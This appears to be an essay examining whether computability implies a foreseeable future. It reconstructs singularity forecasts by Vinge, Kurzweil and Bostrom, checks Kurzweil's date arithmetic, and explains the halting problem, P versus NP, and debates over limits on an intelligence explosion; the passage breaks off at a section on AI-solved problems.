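# Does computability imply a predictable future? Singularity forecasts and their critics

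## What singularity forecasts claim, and the inference from computability

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology changes so fast that it transforms human life. In most versions, machines or enhanced people far more intelligent than any human today play the main role. Mathematicians, computer scientists, inventors and philosophers have forecast such a period since the 1960s, and some have given dates. They disagree about what would cause it, whether it would take hours or decades, and whether anyone could foresee what comes after it.

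Some of these forecasts suggest a further argument, which is rarely spelled out. Computers solve problems, and better computers solve harder ones. If the problems that matter are ones a computer can solve, then machines will solve them sooner or later, and a well-informed person can already describe the resulting world. It is not obvious that any step in this attractive argument follows from the one before.

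### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

This use of "singularity" goes back to a conversation that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958. His colleague John von Neumann had said that ever faster technical progress seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as people know them. The political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, find the same idea half a century earlier in the work of the American historian Henry Adams. In 1904 Adams generalised the doubling rate of coal extraction into a "Law of Acceleration". He later extended the law to human thought, and he expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

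In 1965 I. J. Good, a British statistician, supplied the mechanism that both men had largely left out. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. *The singularity claim* quotes his conclusion that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He was less sure that anyone would build one in the twentieth century, which he considered only more probable than not.

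Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, took up the word "singularity" in 1983. Fisher and Severini read him as the first to assert in print that the singularity was inevitable, though he held that the technical process behind it "cannot yet be predicted" and that this was "not important". *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, the text of his 1993 essay for a NASA symposium, lists four routes to superhuman intelligence: a computer that is intelligent in its own right, a large network that "wakes up", an interface so intimate that its user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. All but the biological route depend largely on hardware. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, mainly because hardware had improved along a steady curve for decades, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Fisher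 and Severini point out that he also counted on rivalry, since the prize is so large that people would do anything to be first.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil turned the idea into a general theory of history. He grants that any single technology eventually levels off. But each technology builds on its predecessors, and he thinks the whole succession grows exponentially. He calls this the law of accelerating returns. According to Fisher and Severini, he traces this growth back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang and projects it forward to the mid-2040s, when he expects human and artificial intelligence to fuse. After that, he expects intelligence to fill the universe.

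### One word, opposite claims

For Vinge, the singularity is the place where prediction gives out. He borrowed the term from mathematics and physics. In mathematics a function has a singularity where it stops behaving regularly. The function 1/x shoots off to infinity as x approaches zero. The absolute value of x stays finite there, but its graph has a sharp corner, and at the corner the notion of a slope breaks down. The corner is the better picture of what Vinge meant. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) he described a place where some regularity disappears, and not necessarily one where anything becomes infinite. Popular accounts tend to put the infinity back. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), the name comes from the point where a function breaks down, usually because it has shot off toward infinity. (A plain exponential curve never does this. It has a finite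 value at every date.)

Kurzweil (2005) sets a date for the singularity and describes the world after it. *The Singularity Is Near* has a section titled "Setting a Date for the Singularity" and a chapter on how the coming technologies will affect the body, the brain, longevity, warfare, learning, work and play, including a new way of eating.

Like Kurzweil, Vinge predicted when the singularity would arrive, giving a range of years, but he doubted that anyone could see past it. To the extent that he was right, there is less reason to believe Kurzweil's description of life afterward, so a reader can't fully rely on both forecasts.

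In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson set out to get Vinge's idea a proper critical hearing. Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, reports that he invited 34 people to comment; thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. One of the thirteen was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who took the concept apart into three claims:

- Verticality: at some point technological development becomes extremely fast.
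- Superintelligence: someone creates an intelligence greater than any human's.
- Unpredictability: people before the singularity know little about the world after it, and could not know more.

Bostrom asked whether, if verticality and superintelligence came true but unpredictability did not, we should say that there had been no singularity or that there had been one and Vinge was wrong about its nature. He thought the question was purely verbal but worth settling so that people would stop talking past one another. He doubted unpredictability and regretted that some writers had made it part of the definition.

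In his reply, Vinge treated verticality as a plausible side effect of superintelligence. His own position was that superhuman intelligence is "a plausible eventuality" if technical progress continues for another few years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. "Less understandable" is a much weaker claim than "unknowable". Vinge admitted that his intuition still favoured "unknowable", though he found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible.

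Later definitions still differ on whether a singularity must be unpredictable. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, defines it as a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one, and does not make unpredictability part of the definition. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* does, arguing that we can expect profound changes without knowing what they will be. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, finds acceleration, superintelligence and discontinuity in every careful account, and compares the discontinuity to the event horizon of a black hole, past which no outside observer can see. He also warns that the word covers two quite different stories, one in which machines surpass people and another in which people enhance themselves. By the time he wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom preferred to avoid the word and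 its various meanings in his argument.

### Four steps from computability to a foreseeable future

The thought that a computable world is a foreseeable one comes out as follows when someone writes it down step by step:

1. The problems that matter for the future are computable.
2. People or machines will solve those that are now unsolved or intractable.
3. The solutions lead to one outcome.
4. Someone can know that outcome now.

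This argument is a reconstruction. Kurzweil, Vinge and Bostrom do not set it out in this form, and Kurzweil bases his forecast on trends in technology, not on the theory of computation. Writing the argument out makes its gaps easier to see. A problem can be computable without anyone working on it, and a solution does not determine what people will do with it. An outcome might also be certain even though nobody can work out what it is.

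Much of the argument's appeal comes from words that are easy to confuse. A problem is *computable* if a mechanical procedure gives the right answer for every input after finitely many steps. It is *tractable* if some procedure solves it in a running time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size (n² for an input of size n, for example, but not 2ⁿ), and *intractable* if no procedure does. A process is *deterministic* if its present state and the laws governing it fix every later state. A result is *predictable* if a stated predictor can work it out in advance, to a stated precision, from information available at the time. An outcome is *inevitable* if it comes about whatever people choose to do. An *open problem* is a question that nobody has yet answered, and it may turn out to be tractable, intractable or not computable.

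| Example | Has this property | Lacks this one | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wins from a given position in chess on a board of n by n squares, if both sides play perfectly | Computable | Tractable | A program can search every position, but as n grows its running time outgrows every power of n |
| Whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (Goldbach's conjecture) | Computable | Solved | One of two trivial programs, "print yes" and "print no", is correct; nobody knows which |
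| Whether a given computer program will ever stop | Deterministic (the program's run) | Computable | Each step fixes the next, yet Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure answers the question for every program |
| A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, after a hard push | Deterministic | Predictable far ahead | Tiny errors in measuring the start grow until they swamp the forecast |
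| How much of a gram of radium remains after 1,600 years | Predictable (about half) | Deterministic | On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, nothing fixes when a particular atom decays |
| A person's death | Inevitable | Predictable to the day | Everyone dies, but few know when |
| Tomorrow's 8:15 train | Predictable | Inevitable | Passengers can rely on the timetable, and the company can still cancel the train |

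The table's entry for Goldbach's conjecture bears on step 1, the claim that the important problems are computable. Computability is hard to satisfy only when one procedure must handle infinitely many inputs. Any single question with a yes-or-no answer is computable, for the trivial reason given in the table. "Will there be a singularity by 2045?" is computable for the same reason, which doesn't help anyone answer it.

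### Which steps Kurzweil, Vinge and Bostrom accept

Kurzweil comes nearest to steps 1 and 2 in the prologue to his book. As a boy he read the Tom Swift Jr. stories, in which a young inventor retreats to his basement laboratory and returns with the idea that saves the day. Kurzweil says he still believes their moral, that for every difficulty, in business, health and relationships as well as in science and society, there is an idea that lets people prevail, and "we can find that idea". This is about as strong a claim as anyone could make that open problems will be solved, but it has little to do with computability. A problem such as a failing marriage can't be classed as computable or uncomputable until someone specifies the inputs and what would count as the right answer.

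Vinge had once suggested something similar, that after the singularity people could attain any goal that a human can state and whose success can be measured objectively. The physicist Michael Nielsen, another of the 1998 commentators, replied that even a dominant artificial intelligence would face limits. Signals almost certainly cannot travel faster than light, no algorithm can classify all topological spaces, and some computable problems have no efficient solution. Vinge conceded that these were good examples of clear goals that are out of reach, but he still expected extreme successes elsewhere. Bostrom's position is similar in practice. He thinks a superintelligence could quickly develop many of the technologies that are possible in theory, which commits him to much of step 2 but not all of it.

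The forecasters disagree about step 3, the claim that there is a single outcome. Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, a message to an email list, wrote that the form of the post-human environment is "not at all specified or restricted". Under what Bostrom called the track hypothesis, the makers of the first superintelligence might give it any of a fairly small number of values, and the world would then move inexorably toward the end state defined by that value. Each track has one outcome, but there are several tracks, so step 3 would hold only after the value had been chosen. Kurzweil speaks of the singularity as humanity's "destiny", as Fisher and Severini note, but he also gives a chapter to the perils of the new technologies, including existential risks, which fits poorly with a single outcome.

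Forecasters differ most in how confident they are that anyone can know the outcome now. Fisher and Severini distinguish "strong" believers, who think a radical transformation is inevitable, from "weak" believers, who think it is probable. They count Vinge as a strong believer, which fits their account of his 1983 statement better than it fits his later views. In his 1998 message, he ranked outcomes by how likely he thought they were, and the second was that no singularity happens because programmers never learn to manage complexity. He was also wary of calling the singularity inevitable. When Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young advocate of the singularity, argued that it was both good and practically unavoidable, Vinge sympathised but remarked that many successful ideologies had made the same two claims, whether or not they were true.

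Bostrom is one of the weak believers. He thinks the transformation depends on current technology trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible, and he considers both likely but not guaranteed. In *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, he asks readers to give "substantial probability" to machines outsmarting humans within 50 years. He is bolder than Vinge about the aftermath, and predicted in 1998 that a superintelligence would spread through space at a sizeable fraction of the speed of light. But he added that even someone who knew which value would prevail might find it hard to compute what arrangement of matter would best satisfy it, and so might be unable to predict an outcome that was already settled.

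Of the three, only Kurzweil comes close to accepting all four steps, and he bases the last one on extending a curve into the future rather than on computability. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, a critical account, he treats the law of accelerating returns as proof that the singularity is "not just likely but inevitable".

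## How Kurzweil calculates a date for the singularity

Kurzweil gets his date from a curve that shows how many calculations per second (cps) a person can buy for $1,000. He extends the curve to about 2045, when the machines built in a single year would be able to do a billion times as much calculation as all human brains together. Most of the arithmetic can be redone by hand. Changing some of the assumptions that critics attack barely moves the date, but a modest change in the speed of progress moves it by decades.

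### Moore's law and the technologies before it

Gordon Moore, a pioneer of the integrated circuit, noticed that the number of transistors engineers could fit on a chip doubled at regular intervals, a trend now called Moore's law. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, puts the interval at 24 months. He adds that the smaller circuits also run twice as fast, so computing power quadruples in that time. The trend can't continue forever, because a transistor can't be smaller than an atom, and Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 at the latest.

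For this reason his forecast uses a broader measure, the calculations per second that $1,000 buys after adjusting for inflation. He plotted this for 49 machines from across the twentieth century. Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but his points curved upward because the doubling time shrank. It was three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and about one year by 2001. Moore's law describes only integrated circuits, while his plot also includes machines built with four earlier technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors.

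In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), Kurzweil compares a mobile phone with a computer that took up half a building, which he shared as a student at MIT. The phone was a million times cheaper and a thousand times more powerful, a billionfold gain in computing power per dollar. He expected another billionfold gain in the next 25 years, which would take thirty doublings, or one every ten months.

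### Why a series of S-curves might add up to exponential growth

Each technology in Kurzweil's succession follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then fast, then hardly at all. He expected flat chips to be followed by three-dimensional circuits, probably built from carbon nanotubes.

The law of accelerating returns depends on new technologies arriving on time, because a series of S-curves does not have to add up to an exponential. Suppose that each technology improves computing a thousandfold before it levels off, and that a successor is ready every ten years. Computing then improves a thousandfold per decade, doubling about every year. If the successors instead take ten years to arrive, then twenty, then forty, growth slows down even though each technology still brings a thousandfold improvement.

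Kurzweil's reason for expecting this is feedback, because better computers help engineers design the next ones. The appendix to his 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), turns the idea into a small model. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

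V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V, so dW/dt = c₁c₂W

The solution is W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), which is ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then assumes that spending on computers, N, also grows exponentially (N = c₃e^(c₄t)) and makes the growth of knowledge proportional to N times V. The rate of growth itself then grows exponentially, which he calls double exponential growth. He says this matches the upward bend in his data.

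The forecast date depends heavily on how fast knowledge produces more knowledge. If knowledge, W, grows at a rate proportional to W², it becomes infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil considers this case and rejects it because matter and energy appear to be finite. The appendix leaves out the opposite case, in which each discovery makes the next one harder to find. If dW/dt is proportional to the square root of W, for example, knowledge grows roughly with the square of time, not exponentially. Kurzweil calls his own assumption conservative, arguing that innovations tend to multiply one another's effects, but that is a claim about how research works, and the equations can't establish it.

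Some critics object that exponential growth always runs into a limit. The physicist Theodore Modis, for example, expects the whole series to level off. Kurzweil replies that the limit is very far away. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, and the forecast for 2045 needs only 10²⁶ for $1,000. This seems a fair answer to the objection that physics forbids the forecast, but it gives no reason to expect engineers to keep up the pace.

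### How much computing a brain does

To express computing power in brains, Kurzweil needs an estimate of how many calculations a brain performs per second. He collects several, each based on a small part of the brain that researchers believe they understand. The roboticist Hans Moravec studied the retina, which detects edges and movements about ten million times a second. In his experience, a computer needs around 100 instructions to match each detection, or a billion instructions per second altogether. The brain weighs some 75,000 times as much as the part of the retina that does this work, so scaling by weight gives about 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. A model of how the brain locates sounds gives a similar number, and a simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum gives 10¹⁵. Kurzweil settles on 10¹⁶ calculations per second to be safe. He thinks that copying a particular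 person's mind would take about 10¹⁹, because the simulation would have to follow individual neurons and their connections.

Kurzweil treats the agreement among these estimates as evidence that they are about right. It is weaker evidence than it seems, because all of the estimates assume that the rest of the brain does as much computation per gram, or per neuron, as the part that researchers modeled.

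According to Kurzweil's 2005 chart, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2025. He brought this forward to around 2020 by counting specialised chips and idle computers on the internet. His 2001 essay, which used a slightly higher figure for the brain, gave the date as 2023.

### Human-level AI in 2029, the singularity in 2045

Kurzweil forecasts that in 2029 a machine will pass the Turing test, in which judges converse by text and try to tell a machine from a person. He published this date in 1999. In 2005 he reasoned that affordable hardware would arrive around 2020 and that the software would take about a decade longer. He has also bet on the outcome with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under test rules that Kurzweil considers much harder than the usual ones.

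Kurzweil (2005), in *A singularity q + a*, distinguishes the singularity from human-level machine intelligence, which he calls "just the precursor". He says the singularity will come when machines redesign themselves too quickly for unenhanced people to follow. In remarks quoted in Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*, he gives 2045 as the date when people will multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines.

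The year comes from a comparison between the computing capacity that industry builds in one year and the capacity of all living brains:

| Quantity | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power that $1,000 buys | 10¹⁷ cps | 10²⁶ cps |
| World spending on computing per year | $10¹² | $10¹² |
| Capacity built per year | 10²⁶ cps | 10³⁵ cps |
| Capacity of ten billion brains | 10²⁶ cps | 10²⁶ cps |
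| Machine capacity built per year, relative to all brains | about equal | a billion times greater |

The increase in the top row is surprisingly steep. Going from 10¹⁷ in 2032 to 10²⁶ in 2045 takes thirty doublings in thirteen years, or one every five months, which is faster than anything in Kurzweil's data. He mentions that specialised chips and borrowed internet capacity could raise the earlier figure to 10²⁰. If the later figure also includes them, the doubling time is a more plausible eight months.

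His own fitted curve gives a later date. In the 2001 essay and again in the 2005 appendix, he fits the twentieth-century data with a formula:

log₁₀(cps per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

For 2045 this gives about 2.4 × 10²⁴ cps, roughly a fortieth of what the table requires. According to the appendix, the curve doesn't reach 10²⁶ cps until around 2049. Four years is a small discrepancy in a forecast that looks forty years ahead, but it means the 2045 date is more approximate than it seems.

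As of 2026, Kurzweil has not changed the two dates he gave in 2005. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he again gives 2029 for AI passing the Turing test and "around 2045" for the singularity. In statements from 2022 to 2025, collected under the title *Ray Kurzweil*, he still bases the 2029 forecast on his data on the price of computing.

### What moves the date and what doesn't

Kurzweil points out that his forecast survives large errors in the estimate of the brain. If the brain needs a thousand times more computing than he assumes, he says, the singularity comes about eight years later. An error of a million costs fifteen years and an error of a billion twenty-one. The reason is that a quantity that keeps doubling soon makes up for a bad estimate. If the doubling time is T, the wait for a given target is

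T × log₂(target ÷ starting value)

A thousand is almost exactly ten doublings (2¹⁰ = 1,024), so with a doubling time of one year, a threshold 1,000 times higher delays the date by ten years. Kurzweil calculates a delay of eight years because in his model the doubling time keeps shrinking. His reasoning is correct, and evidence that neurons are far more complicated than he supposed would delay his date by a decade at most.

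Changing the doubling time, by contrast, changes the whole wait in proportion. Suppose Kurzweil's chart is correct up to 2025, so that $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ cps in that year. Reaching 10²⁶ cps then takes 33.2 doublings. The table shows when that would happen at various constant doubling times, and when computing would reach a target 1,000 times higher.

| Doubling time | $1,000 buys 10²⁶ cps | $1,000 buys 10²⁹ cps |
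|---|---|---|
| 7.2 months | 2045 | 2051 |
| 12 months | 2058 | 2068 |
| 16 months | 2069 | 2083 |
| 24 months | 2091 | 2111 |

If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every year, the rate Kurzweil usually quotes, $1,000 won't buy 10²⁶ cps until 2058. For that to happen by 2045, the doubling time has to keep getting shorter. Kurzweil now puts it at about sixteen months, which is consistent with his statement that a dollar bought 11,200 times as much computing in 2024 as in 2005. At that rate, the date moves to 2069.

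Kurzweil's best reply is probably that hardware prices reflect only part of the gain. In the collected statements, he says the real gain is the improvement in hardware multiplied by the improvement in software, since better algorithms get more out of the same chip. If algorithms also doubled in efficiency every sixteen months, effective computing power would double every eight months, and the date would return to 2047. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on a trend in software that the famous chart doesn't measure.

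### Why a billion?

AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts of artificial intelligence, reconstructed the calculation step by step. In *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, the group objects that the calculation compares all human brains with the hardware built in one year, rather than with all the hardware in use. The group considers this a minor gap, and the arithmetic supports that view. If production doubles every year, all the computers ever built add up to at most 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 times the latest year's output, so counting them all would bring the date forward by a year at most.

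A more damaging objection concerns Kurzweil's threshold of a billion times the intelligence of all humanity. On his figures, machines built in the early 2030s already match humanity, and AI Impacts finds it unclear why this would not be a profound disruption if a billionfold excess would be. The group allows that the billion might serve as an upper bound, a point by which something disruptive should surely have happened. Kurzweil says only that equality would not yet be a profound expansion of intelligence. He may be right, but a thousandfold excess would surely be profound. If growth is exponential at a constant rate from 2032 to 2045, machines reach a thousandfold excess in 2036 and a millionfold excess in about 2041. Kurzweil describes no event that distinguishes 2045 from these earlier years.

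Kurzweil has also changed the threshold without changing the date. In the 2024 book, he describes people extending their minds "many millions-fold" by 2045, while his earlier statements gave the figure as a billion. The two are not quite the same quantity, since the 2005 calculation measures a year's production and the later figure measures the growth of human minds. Still, if the target can shrink by a factor of a thousand while the date stays fixed, the date doesn't look like the result of a calculation.

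### From hardware to a changed society

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil calls hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" and says that the software of intelligence matters even more. He favoured developing that software by copying the design of the brain. The resolution of brain scans was doubling every year, and he expected an understanding of the brain to follow. In Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity*, he predicts that the brain will be reverse engineered by 2029. AI Impacts objects that he shows software improving fast "in some sense" but never converts that progress into years, so nobody can tell whether the software will be ready when the hardware is. The neuroscientist David Linden thinks Kurzweil confuses collecting data with understanding it.

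A defender could answer that the software need not come from neuroscience. Kurzweil also suggested training massively parallel neural networks and having computers read the world's literature, which is fairly close to how the language models he praised in his 2024 book were trained. So he may be right about the software even if Linden is right about the brain. But then the date for human-level AI depends on progress in training methods, and a curve of prices doesn't show when those methods will be good enough.

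Capacity also has to be put to use. By Kurzweil's count, the atoms in a kilogram of rock perform about 10⁴² calculations per second without producing intelligence. He also estimated in 2005 that at least 99 percent of the capacity of computers on the internet lay idle. Yet the comparison that yields 2045 assumes that machines will always run at full capacity. If 99 percent stayed idle, fewer than seven further doublings of capacity would make up the difference, so the date could still be about right. It is harder to correct for calculations that nobody has organised toward a purpose, like those in the rock, because more of them need not produce more intelligence.

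Kurzweil's largest inference is from intelligent machines to a changed society. He supports it with the claim that computation "will ultimately drive everything that is important", including energy, manufacturing and medicine. This resembles the first step of the argument from computability, that the problems that matter are computable, but it is a prediction about the economy, not a result in the theory of computation. His singularity also requires that devices connecting brains to computers be built and that many people accept them. Cheaper computing might make such devices possible, but that doesn't mean people will want them or governments will allow them.

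In his 2024 book, Kurzweil predicts that life on earth will be transformed for the better by 2045 if people meet the scientific, ethical, social and political challenges. If they fail, he writes, "our very survival is in question". He adds, "We cannot say with confidence what life will be like after the Singularity."

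## Computable problems and problems that will be solved

Step 1 of the argument from computability is that the problems that matter are computable. This is trivially true of any single yes-or-no question but false of some infinite families of questions. Step 2 is that people or machines will solve problems that are now unsolved or intractable. This is false of problems that are intractable in the strict sense. For open problems, it is much easier to believe than it was a year ago, because in the autumn of 2026 AI systems produced proofs for several of the most famous questions in mathematics.

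### Turing's machine and the halting problem

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that works on an endless paper tape divided into squares. The machine reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules determines what it writes there, which way it moves and which rule comes next. These machines give the idea of a mechanical procedure an exact definition. A problem is computable if one of them solves it for every input, however much time and tape that takes. Turing argued that such machines can do anything a person can do by following rules with pencil and paper. Nearly all computer scientists accept this, although it isn't a claim anyone can prove.

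Some programs stop and others run forever. It would be useful to have a program, call it HALTS, that takes any program together with its input and correctly reports which of the two will happen. Nobody can write one, for the following reason:

1. Suppose that someone has written HALTS.
2. A programmer can then use it to build another program, CONTRARY, which takes the text of any program P as its input. CONTRARY first runs HALTS to find out what P does when its input is its own text. If the report is that P stops, CONTRARY goes into an endless loop. If the report is that P runs forever, CONTRARY stops.
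3. Now run CONTRARY on its own text. If HALTS reports that CONTRARY will stop, it loops forever. If HALTS reports that it will run forever, it stops.

HALTS gives a wrong report in both cases, which contradicts the assumption that it is always right.

The proof rules out a single program that works for every case, but it doesn't prevent anyone from settling a particular case. For example, a program could check the even numbers from 4 upward and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. It would stop only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, so HALTS would settle the conjecture. Without HALTS, mathematicians have to look for a proof, and they may not find one.

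In 1953 the American mathematician Henry Rice extended the result to almost every general question about what programs do, such as whether a program ever outputs a user's password. No procedure can answer such a question correctly for all programs. So step 1 is false if the problems that matter include guaranteeing the behaviour of arbitrary software, though engineers do prove things about particular programs.

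### Why any finite list of questions is computable

The reasoning that makes Goldbach's conjecture computable also works for a list of questions. Imagine a hundred yes-or-no questions about the year 2100, worded precisely enough that each has one true answer. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible lists of answers, or about 10³⁰. For each list there is a very short program that ignores its input, prints the list and stops. One of these programs is right about everything. All hundred questions are therefore computable, even if nobody ever finds out which program it is. (Mathematicians of the intuitionist school, who accept that a thing exists only when someone can produce it, reject this reasoning. The standard theory of computation allows it.)

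Step 1 therefore holds for any finite list of precise questions, but a forecaster would still need a way to identify the right program.

The economist Abigail Devereaux connects the singularity with computability more directly than Kurzweil does. In *Approaching the Singularity Behind the Veil of Incomputability* (2019), she calls the singularity "a theory of computability", meaning a theory of what physically possible computers can decide. She separates what is computable in principle from what someone can compute in practice. This distinction matters here because a correct program can still need longer than the age of the universe to finish. Whether a process is computable is also a separate question from whether anyone can run it faster than it happens. She thinks practical limits on computation will keep experts from seeing the future of a society, however much computers improve, which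 is the opposite of the conclusion the four-step argument needs.

### Polynomial and exponential time

For an input of size n, a running time that grows like n³ is polynomial, and one that grows like 2ⁿ is exponential. At 2ⁿ, each extra unit of input doubles the work.

The difference is clearest when computers get faster. A computer that is a million times faster can handle an input 100 times larger if the procedure takes n³ steps, because 100³ is a million. If the procedure takes 2ⁿ steps, the input can grow by only about 20 units, because 2²⁰ is about a million. The table gives the largest input that a machine can handle if it has time for 10¹⁵ steps, and the largest it can handle if it becomes a million or ten billion times faster. Kurzweil expects the computing power of a $1,000 machine to grow by a factor of ten billion between 2025 and 2045.

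| Steps needed | Time for 10¹⁵ steps | A million times faster | Ten billion times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| n³ | 100,000 | 10 million | 215 million |
| n¹⁰ | 31 | 125 | 316 |
| 1.1ⁿ | 362 | 507 | 603 |
| 2ⁿ | 49 | 69 | 83 |

If a problem takes 2ⁿ steps, Kurzweil's two decades of accelerating progress raise the largest manageable input size from 49 to 83. The middle rows show that the formal distinction between tractable and intractable problems is only a rough guide to which ones can be solved in practice. A procedure that takes n¹⁰ steps counts as efficient, but at these sizes it is slower than one that takes 1.1ⁿ steps.

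Some problems are provably intractable. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can determine the winner from every position in chess on an n-by-n board, if the rules set no limit on moves without a capture. They showed how to build chess positions that simulate any exponential-time computation. An argument much like Turing's shows that some of those computations can't be done in polynomial time, so no polynomial-time algorithm can exist for chess either. Faster hardware shortens each step but doesn't change how quickly the number of steps grows with the size of the board.

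This theorem does not apply to ordinary chess, which has finitely many positions, so a large enough table of answers would cover them all. Computers beat every human at the game, but nobody has worked out the result of perfect play.

For many practical problems, nobody knows whether they are tractable. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some procedure solves in polynomial time. The class NP contains those for which a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time. A completed Sudoku, for example, is quick to check but can be hard to find. In 3-SAT, a standard NP problem, the input is a list of three-part conditions such as "A is true or B is false or C is true", and the question is whether any choice of true and false meets all of them. If 3-SAT has a polynomial-time procedure, so does every problem in NP, and P equals NP. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI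 models have already cracked math secrets*, reported in late November that whether P equals NP was still an open question and that most computer scientists believe the two classes differ. They add that a proof of P = NP might not provide a method fast enough to use.

P versus NP is a question about intractability, but it is not itself intractable because it is a single question with no input that could grow. Someone might settle it next year. For generalised chess, by contrast, mathematicians have already shown that no fast general method exists. Step 2 is plausible only if "intractable" means "nobody can do it yet", as it often does in everyday speech.

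### Does complexity theory limit what AI can do?

Some critics of singularity forecasts think that intractable problems would stop any intelligence explosion. Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, argued that most interesting problems get harder much faster than they get bigger, and that designing minds is probably one of them. Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, thought that mathematicians who work on computationally hard problems would never run out of work. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern turned their remarks into an explicit argument in order to attack it. In this argument, most tasks that agents face belong to hard classes such as NP, so agents can solve only small instances of them. The best agent will therefore solve instances only slightly larger than its rivals can, earn only slightly larger rewards and make little difference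 in the long run. The argument then extends this conclusion from each AI to all AIs together.

Gwern's best reply is that theorems about hardness usually concern exact answers in the worst case, which people seldom need. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is a standard example of a hard problem. Yet researchers have found the shortest route for one set of 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474 percent of the shortest possible length. Naam's examples include some cases of protein folding. A few years later AlphaFold 2, a program from the AI company DeepMind, accurately predicted the shapes of many natural proteins without solving the general problem. People can also make a problem easier, for example by painting lines on a warehouse floor for a robot that navigates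 badly.

Gwern also argues that small advantages can have large effects. Gwern calculates from chess ratings that the program Komodo would score about 94 percent against Magnus Carlsen at his peak and would win 99.8 percent of five-game matches. This calculation ignores draws because it treats the expected score as the chance of winning, but an edge does grow over a series of games. A shipping company that cuts its costs by one or two percent can beat its rivals when profit margins are that thin.

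Naam's most precise claim is that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 percent as intelligent as itself. Doubling the effort raises the achievable intelligence by a factor of √2, or about 1.41 times the team's level, which is about 70 percent of the AI's level of 2. Gwern answers that the AI could simply copy itself to get a successor 100 percent as intelligent.

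In a later post Naam used a different model, in which a designer of intelligence 1 can build a mind of intelligence 2. If the difficulty of building a mind is the square of its intelligence, and the work done is proportional to the designer's intelligence, a designer of intelligence I builds a successor of intelligence 2√I. Successive generations then have intelligence 1, 2, 2.8, 3.4, 3.7 and so on, approaching 4, so there is no explosion. But this assumes that every generation has the same computing power, and Naam acknowledged that he had left out the steady improvement in hardware. If computing power doubles with each generation, the same model gives 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, which is exponential growth.

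Gwern's objection to the fixed budget is therefore correct, but it is weaker against some versions of Naam's worry. Suppose the difficulty grows exponentially with intelligence, as eˣ for a mind of intelligence x. Even if computing power doubles with each generation, the successive levels of intelligence are 1, 2, 3.4, 4.6, 5.6 and 6.5. After the third generation, each gain is smaller than the one before, and the gains shrink toward about 0.7. Nobody knows which curve is right, or whether intelligence is a quantity that can have a curve. The theory of computation doesn't help, because it deals with well-defined problems and "design a better mind" isn't one yet.

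The argument from typical cases and approximations is also incomplete. Shortcuts make problems easier, but human engineers use them too, so they give AI no particular advantage. To show that AI has one, Gwern has to rely on the other replies, such as greater speed, the accumulation of small gains and the ease of copying software. Some problems are also designed to resist shortcuts. Cryptographers want the typical case to be hard, and a nearly correct key does not work. Gwern points out that spies get around this by stealing keys, planting faulty software or intercepting computers in the post, which gets them the secret without solving the mathematical problem.

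Overall, I. J. Good's intelligence explosion survives this objection, but step 2 is only partly repaired. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on a complexity theory blog, describes a present in which AI and other advances already provide most of the good consequences of P = NP while codes remain unbreakable. This fairly describes what good approximations can do, but it does not imply that machines will solve every hard problem exactly.

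### Famous problems that AI systems have solved

Benchmarks give limited evidence about open problems, because even a hard one, such as FrontierMath Tier 4 from the research institute Epoch AI, consists of questions whose authors know the answers. Better evidence began to appear in September 2026.

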